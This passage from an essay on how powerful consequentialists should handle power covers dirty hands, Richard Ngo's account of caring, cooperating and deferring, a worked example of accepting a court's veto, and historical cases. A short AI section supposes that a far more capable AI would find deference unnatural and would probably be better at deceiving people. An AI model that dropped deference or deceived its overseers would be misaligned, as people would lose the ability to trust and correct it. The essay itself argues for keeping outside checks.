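Without such a penalty, the idea of dirty hands is easy to abuse. Voters may want a leader who would make the corrupt deal only when it was necessary, but some of the candidates most willing to make it would also make it when it wasn't. Goodin's point still applies to most of a leader's work, which consists of taxes, pensions and other policies that affect thousands of people at once. The hard cases are emergencies, where leaders have as much trouble as anyone else telling real exceptions from apparent ones,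 and the advice they get is often less honest.

### Agents of very unequal ability

Richard Ngo's essay *Moral strategies at different capability levels* (2022) compares caring about others' welfare, cooperating with them and deferring to them. Caring mainly suits dealings with much less capable beings, such as infants and animals. Cooperation, which includes honesty and fairness, suits agents of similar ability. Deference suits dealings with a much more capable agent whom one has good reason to trust.

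On this account, someone who becomes far more capable than everyone else may naturally stop cooperating with people and start looking after them. Ngo thinks caring alone can easily lead to conflict, because people value things besides their welfare, may disagree about what it consists of, and can't fully trust the motives of whoever is looking after them.

A sufficiently powerful agent would win a conflict with weaker people, so fear of conflict won't protect them. The agent might even be able to choose their desires for them. Ngo thinks that existing people's ability to pursue their goals matters in itself, and that preserving it matters more than increasing it. A consequentialist can include this among the results she counts. If she does, she has a reason not to override people's choices even when she knows better than they do what would make them happy.

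Ngo also applies this to AI. He thinks deference is unnatural for an agent much more capable than those around it, and an AI system that did what its users intended, however capable it became, would be an extreme example. People would also struggle to know whether to trust a more capable agent, because it would probably be better at deceiving them. People may also have power over AI systems. In a later comment on *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano says arguments like his help clarify unusual cases, such as our obligations to those systems.

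Ngo hopes that decision theory can give the strong a reason to cooperate even with the weak. Someone who didn't yet know whether she would be strong or weak might commit to keeping her word in either case. Updateless reasoning could then give her a reason to honour that commitment after learning that she is strong. But he finds it very unclear how far people should reason this way, and a ruler who has known for years that she is strong may see no reason to decide as if she didn't know.

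### Giving someone else a veto

A powerful consequentialist can also replace some of the outside checks that power has removed. Suppose a president will see 20 apparent emergencies in which breaking the law looks best, and only 3 are real. Breaking it does 10 units of good in a real emergency and 5 units of harm in a false one. If she acts on all of them, the total is

3 × 10 − 17 × 5 = −55.

Now suppose she needs a court's approval, and the court blocks 80% of the false emergencies and 20% of the real ones. The total becomes

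2.4 × 10 − 3.4 × 5 = +7.

If she wants good results, she should want the court. She would get better results without it only if the good done by breaking the law in a real emergency were more than about 23 times the harm done by breaking it in a false one. Someone who thinks civilisation is at stake may believe this, but she also has to consider how much she could endanger by breaking the law in a false emergency.

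Critics she can dismiss are a poor substitute. In the press release *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?*, Nathanael Fast recommends that leaders surround themselves with people who aren't afraid to challenge them. But leaders will feel less need for this help as they become more powerful, according to the same press release. John Antonakis, who worked on the Swiss experiments, wants organisations to limit how much power and discretion leaders have in the first place, as he explains in Management Issues' *Power, corruption and testosterone*.

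A veto is most useful when nobody could undo the harm. Disclosure works only if the people who learn of a breach can respond, for example by withdrawing their money or voting the leader out. An audit comes even later and depends on what the auditors get to see. FTX had outside auditors for 2020 and 2021, yet John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls.

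Accepting limits can also restore some of the cooperation that power drives away. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped repaying many of his bankers. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that lenders became much more willing to trust the Crown after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament could prevent such defaults. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government needed to borrow because it was at war, but lenders still had to believe they would be repaid.

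A president who accepts a court's veto in a calm year will want to override it when it blocks something she feels sure about. If she can, the veto is only advice, so she has to make it difficult to override beforehand, for example by giving the judges secure terms and the army a duty to obey the court. The Romans appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for centuries the dictators gave up their power. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar took it for life, when both men had armies that would follow them against the state.

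The people with the veto may also be wrong or corrupt. Schindler could hardly have asked Nazi officials to approve his plans for protecting his workers. But a ruler who distrusts the existing overseers can look for better ones, and should prefer people who would bear the harm if she were mistaken. If she rejects every overseer because none understands the danger as well as she does, she is relying on the same judgment that the overseer was supposed to check.
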